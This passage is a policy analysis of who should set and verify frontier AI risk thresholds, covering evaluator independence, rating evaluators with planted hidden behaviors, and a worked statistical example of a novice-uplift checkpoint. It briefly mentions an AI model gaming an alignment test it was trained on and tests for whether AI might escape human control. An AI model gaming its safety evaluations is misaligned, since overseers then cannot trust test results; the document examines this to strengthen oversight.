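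In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) say independent bodies should help set the thresholds as well as verify them. They count universities, standards bodies and civil society groups as independent, but would not automatically count industry-wide initiatives, which leading developers fund almost entirely. In a separate paper from their center at Berkeley, they recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. These recommendations answer the complaint that outsiders criticize company thresholds without offering any, but they don't give companies a reason to adopt stricter ones.

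Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also do well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. She thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, so the evidence should be public.

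This is a good argument against licensing anyone to certify that a model will stay under control, but a weaker one against writing criteria for dangers that testers understand better. It also counts against the November arrangement, in which METR saw the evidence but other researchers could not examine most of the important parts.

### Rating and assigning evaluators

If developers choose their evaluators, they can shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. One proposed remedy is for a public body to keep a list of qualified evaluators, rate their work, and assign one to each developer. Developers would pay evaluators through a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment that made pollution auditors more honest.

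Take four invented evaluators who would wrongly pass an unsafe model 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. A developer that knows their reputations and wants an easy pass will pick the last. Under random assignment, the average chance of a false pass is

(5 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 ≈ 19%

If the public body then discovers how lenient the fourth evaluator is and removes it from the list, the average falls to about 12%. Assigning evaluators stops the developer from choosing the worst one, but removing that evaluator from the list requires rating them.

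Rating evaluators is the harder part, because the public body cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn who was right. It could plant a dangerous ability or hidden behavior in some models, give them to evaluators, and count how many each evaluator catches. It should include some harmless models too, or an evaluator could get a perfect rating by failing every model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

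Assigning evaluators would also require separate lists for different dangers, because a group that is good at biology may know little about cyberattacks. Some of those lists would currently have only one or two names.

### A small and closely connected field

The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks to study one kind of risk at one company. If five developers each needed similar work on four kinds of risk twice a year, the 40 assessments would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or 24 people working full time for a year. METR lists about two dozen technical staff, who also do research and build tests. Money is less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. People at METR have argued that companies' unwillingness to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity does.

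Many people qualified to evaluate frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and is one of the October reviewers, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators may also want jobs at a developer later. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from a research center that hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

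Anthropic's rules on family ties, romantic relationships and living arrangements address part of this objection, but they don't cover friendship or career hopes. If someone leaves a firm's audit team to become a company's finance chief, US law makes the firm wait a year before it can audit that company. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, but the field is small, and the rule would leave fewer people to do the work.

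METR responds mostly by disclosing its conflicts of interest and avoiding financial ones. Its record makes this response somewhat more credible. METR has publicly told Anthropic that one report did not support its conclusion, that another could not confidently rule out misalignment, and that the company may have crossed a threshold it had not yet declared. An evaluator trying mainly to please Anthropic would not have published those findings.

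Disclosure does less to solve the problem of dependence on access, because an evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. One defence is to work with several developers, so that losing one does not end the evaluator's business. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where noted, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is much better than the result in November. However, all four companies had chosen to take part, and a legal right of access would protect evaluators better than any number of voluntary agreements.

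Giving evaluators more access also creates more places from which someone can steal a model or its secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If ten evaluators had employee-like access to every developer, the least secure evaluator's defenses would matter as much as the developers' own, so a licensing body would have to test evaluators' security as well as their skill.

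## One AI checkpoint worked through under three criteria-setters

The checkpoint in this section is invented. A developer wants to know whether its new model would help novices with a dangerous laboratory task, so it tests novices on a harmless task that needs similar skills. It recruits 200 people without relevant training and randomly splits them into two groups of 100. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the model. The model passes if its uplift, the increase in the success rate, is below 15 percentage points. Ten people succeed without the model and 19 succeed with it.

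### The decision rule settles the result

The estimated uplift is 9 points, but in groups this small a few lucky or unlucky people can move it a long way. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error, which here is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1 to 19 points. A less demanding choice is a one-sided 80% bound, a ceiling that should lie above the true uplift in 80% of such trials. It comes to about 13 points.

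The criterion "Uplift must be below 15 points" does not specify which of these figures must be below 15. The table shows three possible rules. Its last two columns give the approximate chance of each error in a trial of this size, assuming an unsafe model truly adds 20 points, a safe one adds 5, and 10% of people succeed unaided.

| What must be below 15 points | This model | Unsafe model passes | Safe model is stopped |
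|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate (9) | Passes | 16% | 2% |
| The one-sided 80% bound (13) | Passes | 4% | 10% |
| The upper end of the 95% interval (19) | Fails | 0.3% | 42% |

Each of these rules is statistically defensible. The model passes at any one-sided confidence level up to about 89% and fails at any higher level.

A bigger trial with the same success rates would narrow the interval. With 261 people per group, its upper end would fall just below 15, so the model would pass even the strict rule. But a second trial would not reproduce those rates exactly. If the true uplift is 9 points, the model has only about an even chance of passing in a trial of that size, because the estimate is as likely to be above 9 as below it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 530 people per group.

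### Points, ratios and the choice of task

A real trial shows how much else the criterion has to specify. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off, only 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI.

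This result would easily pass the invented criterion. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 7 points, because so few people succeeded in either group. But a 15-point rise from a 10% success rate is also a 2.5-fold increase, and the criterion could just as well have used that ratio. Hong and colleagues could not rule out a 2.62-fold increase, so the same result would then narrowly fail.

The choice of task matters at least as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' overall accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to just over 17%. That gain of about 12 points would pass a rule based on the estimate. On a virology test in the same study, their average score rose from 5% to 28%, a 23-point gain that would fail the same rule. A criteria-setter who expects a model to be good at answering questions and poor at guiding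 hands-on work can largely determine the result by choosing the task.

### The developer writes the rule

Each rule here fits the incentives of the party it is assigned to, but a developer, a regulator or a third party could choose a different one.

The developer has tried the model on a few dozen of its staff and expects an uplift of about 10 points. It writes a rule based on the estimate, and the model passes. The developer's staff may sincerely think of the estimate as "the result". But they know more than anyone about how the trial is likely to turn out, and a pass lets the company start selling the model. A false stop would cost the company months of revenue, while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a false pass.

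The developer also doesn't have to ask anyone else how much uplift is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 0% on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

Without an analysis plan like a drug sponsor's, the developer can still make choices after the data arrive, such as which participants to count. In a cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found that 68.8% of all participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference of 13.5 points. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference of 17.2 points. With a 15-point limit on the estimated difference, the model passes if the developer counts all participants but fails if it counts only the regular attenders.

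Both analyses are reasonable. Counting everyone preserves the random split between the groups, while counting only regular attenders better reflects a determined attacker, who would not drop out. The researchers had registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and they reported both results. A developer without such a plan could find a good argument for whichever analysis gives a pass, or run several tests and report only the best result.

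### A regulator writes the rule

The regulator knows less about the model and hasn't heard of the staff trial. It may know more about the danger, for instance from intelligence about how many people are attempting the real task. It doesn't profit from a pass, although a government that wants fast growth may pressure it to grant one. Its officials expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay, so they require the whole 95% interval to be below 15 points, and the model fails.

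Nobody can tell from this trial whether that is a false stop. With 100 people per group, the rule would stop 42% of models that add only 5 points, so it could easily be one. The developer and customers who wanted the model for legitimate work would bear much of the loss, while the regulator would lose very little.

If the regulator specified the interval but not the number of people, the developer could keep recruiting people and checking the results until the model passed. As in a drug trial, repeated checks raise the chance of a false pass, so the rule has to fix both the number of people and the number of checks.

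It should also make the trial large enough to give a safe model a fair chance of passing, which is expensive. Each participant in the real trial could attend 39 four-hour sessions. At that rate, a trial with 530 people per group would need about 165,000 hours of participants' time to test one model for one danger. Officials who don't pay for the trial may underestimate its cost. The developer may also have a newer model by the time the trial ends.

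### A third party writes the rule

The third party is a testing institute that has worked with several developers' models and knows how such trials go wrong. But it sees only what the developers show it, and it can't make anyone use its criterion. It settles on the 80% bound, which a developer might accept and a regulator might tolerate, and the model passes.

The institute may gain fees, access to models or influence if developers adopt its rule. Either error would do it little harm beyond damage to its reputation, which may come years after a false pass. If its rule had required only "a suitable one-sided bound", the institute could have determined the result by choosing the confidence level after seeing the data, since the 80% bound of 13.2 points passes and the 90% bound of 15.3 points fails.

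Needing companies' consent can lead even a well-meaning outsider to choose a lenient rule. When Anterola and colleagues drafted a common threshold for automated AI research, they had to reconcile OpenAI's wording, which amounts to five times the normal pace of progress for several months, with Anthropic's, which is double the normal pace. They chose five times the normal pace for at least three months, as a minimum standard that every company should be willing to accept. They calculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved on an earlier model at about 2.7 times the normal pace. That is well below their threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's rule, although that rule has further conditions.

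A low common minimum standard is better than none, but one chosen because people would agree to it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. Third parties that sell their services have a further incentive to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly chosen triggers for audits could encourage auditors to "churn out" low-quality audits.

### What experts and institutions propose

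Under most published positions, different parties would decide different parts of this checkpoint. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators set the tolerable level of harm and, for now, have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds such as the 15-point limit.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, wants thresholds set before development begins. It accepts that risk thresholds involve difficult trade-offs between values and calls for a "multilateral discussion" of them. It does not say who should decide if the participants disagree, as the three parties above might.

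*Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's early policy from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), goes further. It recommends that a government agency or an industry body eventually standardize risk thresholds, and that outsiders examine companies' test methods as well as their results. It also suggests numbers. In the literature it surveys, the maximum tolerable frequency of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. The most lenient limit is a million times higher than the strictest, so criteria-setters who borrow from other industries still have most of the decision to make.

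In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk while companies have to prove they meet it. Even regulators of the same technology disagree about acceptable risk. The United States allows a reactor a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and France allows 1 in 100,000. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to show that the cost of reducing risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

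The British AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, discussed the same question with company staff, EU officials, and nuclear and aviation experts at the AI Action Summit. According to OECD.AI's account, participants agreed that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to help set the thresholds. Some doubted that AI could have numerical risk limits like aviation's, but others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits.

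The best evidence of wider expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 experts invited, most of them from an OECD network, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
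| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of all the main stakeholders | 1.08 |

Experts clearly rejected letting companies set the criteria, even temporarily. Their support for panels is harder to interpret. The statement listed governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so most respondents could find their own group in it. It also did not specify how a panel would decide. A panel choosing between the three rules in the example might split the same way the three parties do.

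Under the survey's joint option, governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them. Koessler and colleagues recommend something close to this, and the experts were neutral on it on average. They were also neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model. They agreed much more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that accredited third parties should verify whether a model has crossed one (1.28). Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, and only about 125 people answered the question on who should set thresholds.

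### Can values and technique be separated?

These proposals mostly assume that one party can decide how much risk is acceptable while another works out which test shows it. In part of the example, this works well. Suppose officials decide that the public will tolerate at most 3 more successful attempts at the dangerous task each year. Experts estimate that 20 novices attempt it each year and that results on the stand-in carry over. The limit is then

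3 / 20 = 15 percentage points

If the experts learn that 60 people attempt it, the limit falls to 5 points, and the model fails even on the estimate. The officials' judgement about harm hasn't changed, and they didn't need to know anything about laboratory work to make it.

The standard of evidence is harder to assign. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements in their technical work. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

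If safe and unsafe models are equally common, the error rates in the first table imply that the rule based on the estimate does the least expected damage only when a false pass is less than about two-thirds as harmful as a false stop. The strict rule is best only when a false pass is more than about nine times as harmful, and the 80% bound is best in between. A statistician who uses a 95% interval out of habit is therefore making a judgement about the relative harm of the two errors, perhaps without noticing. For help with a biological weapon, a ratio well above nine seems easy to defend.

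One objection is that scientists can report the strength of the evidence and leave others to decide whether it is enough. In the example, the laboratory could report that the model passes at confidence levels up to 89%. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports such a figure has already accepted it as correct, which requires another judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient. This is true, but this judgement is often much smaller, and the laboratory can reduce it further by publishing results both for all participants and for regular attenders.

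Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable*, reject Rudner's conclusion. They argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values, and that using those values would encourage wishful thinking. They add that scientists can avoid one kind of arbitrariness by fixing the standard in advance. That would stop the testing institute from choosing between the 80% and 90% bounds after seeing the data, but it does not show which one to choose. They also distinguish accepting a scientific claim from making a practical decision. A go/no-go checkpoint is a practical decision, so someone has to weigh the consequences of error even if their argument about science is right.

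Technical limits can also constrain the value judgement. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what a developer can conclude when a model gives no harmful answers in a test. If the unacceptable rate is 1 harmful answer in 100, 299 independent prompts keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. By the same formula, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts, three times the number Kaur uses as a practical ceiling. Officials who set that limit without consulting testers could not practically use this method to show that any model met it, and would need a better kind of test.

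So the two judgements overlap, but they are distinct enough to give to different people. A public authority can choose the tolerable harm and the acceptable rates of false passes and false stops. Technical experts can choose the task, the size of the trial and the analysis. Some choices involve both judgements, such as whether to use points or a ratio, and whether to count people who drop out. For these, the experts can show officials what each option would mean, and the officials can choose before anyone has results. Ziosi and colleagues still consider how to set acceptable risk for frontier AI an open problem, and they propose that the affected public help solve it alongside developers, researchers and standards bodies.

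### The same checkpoint with the jobs divided

Suppose that on March 1, after public consultation, the authority publishes a limit of 15 points. It also requires that a model exactly at the limit pass no more than 2.5% of the time, and that a model adding only 9 points pass about 80% of the time. Meeting both requirements takes the strict rule and a trial of about 530 people per group.

The developer and outside experts propose the stand-in task and an analysis plan, and the authority accepts both on April 15. An independent laboratory, paid from a fund that all developers contribute to, runs the trial with 532 people per group. The developer sees no results until the end. Again, 10% of people succeed without the model (53) and 19% succeed with it (101). The 95% interval for the difference now runs from about 5 to 13 points. The model passes, and a named official signs the decision and answers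 for both kinds of error.

A month later, a grader reports that an ambiguous instruction may have led the laboratory to fail some people who had really succeeded. The authority needs a way to correct this without letting anyone rewrite the criterion to suit the result, so it published the following procedure on March 1 along with the limit:

1. Anyone may report an error. The laboratory records the date, who found the error and whether that person knew the results.
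2. Graders who don't know which group a participant belonged to check everybody's work again. They also recheck a random sample after every trial, whether or not anyone has complained.
3. The laboratory publishes the result under both the original and the corrected grading.
4. If the two lead to different decisions, the stricter one applies while a reviewer with no stake in the model decides between them, within 30 days.
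5. A change to the limit itself applies only to later models, unless the authority finds an urgent danger and publishes its reasons.

The new check adds 14 successes to the group with the model and 2 to the other, for totals of 115 and 55. The estimated uplift is now 11.3 points and the upper end of the interval is 15.6, so the model no longer passes. The developer must suspend sales while the reviewer decides whether the regrading was sound, and may fund another trial of a size the authority approves.

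The same procedure would have applied if the model had failed at first and the developer had reported mistakes in the other direction. The 30-day deadline limits the harm from a false alarm, though the company could still lose a month of sales.

If officials later decide that the 15-point limit is too strict and raise it to 18, they must keep publishing how each new model would have done under the original limit. Anyone can then see how far a series of small changes has moved the limit, as they can with the original baselines for weapons costs.
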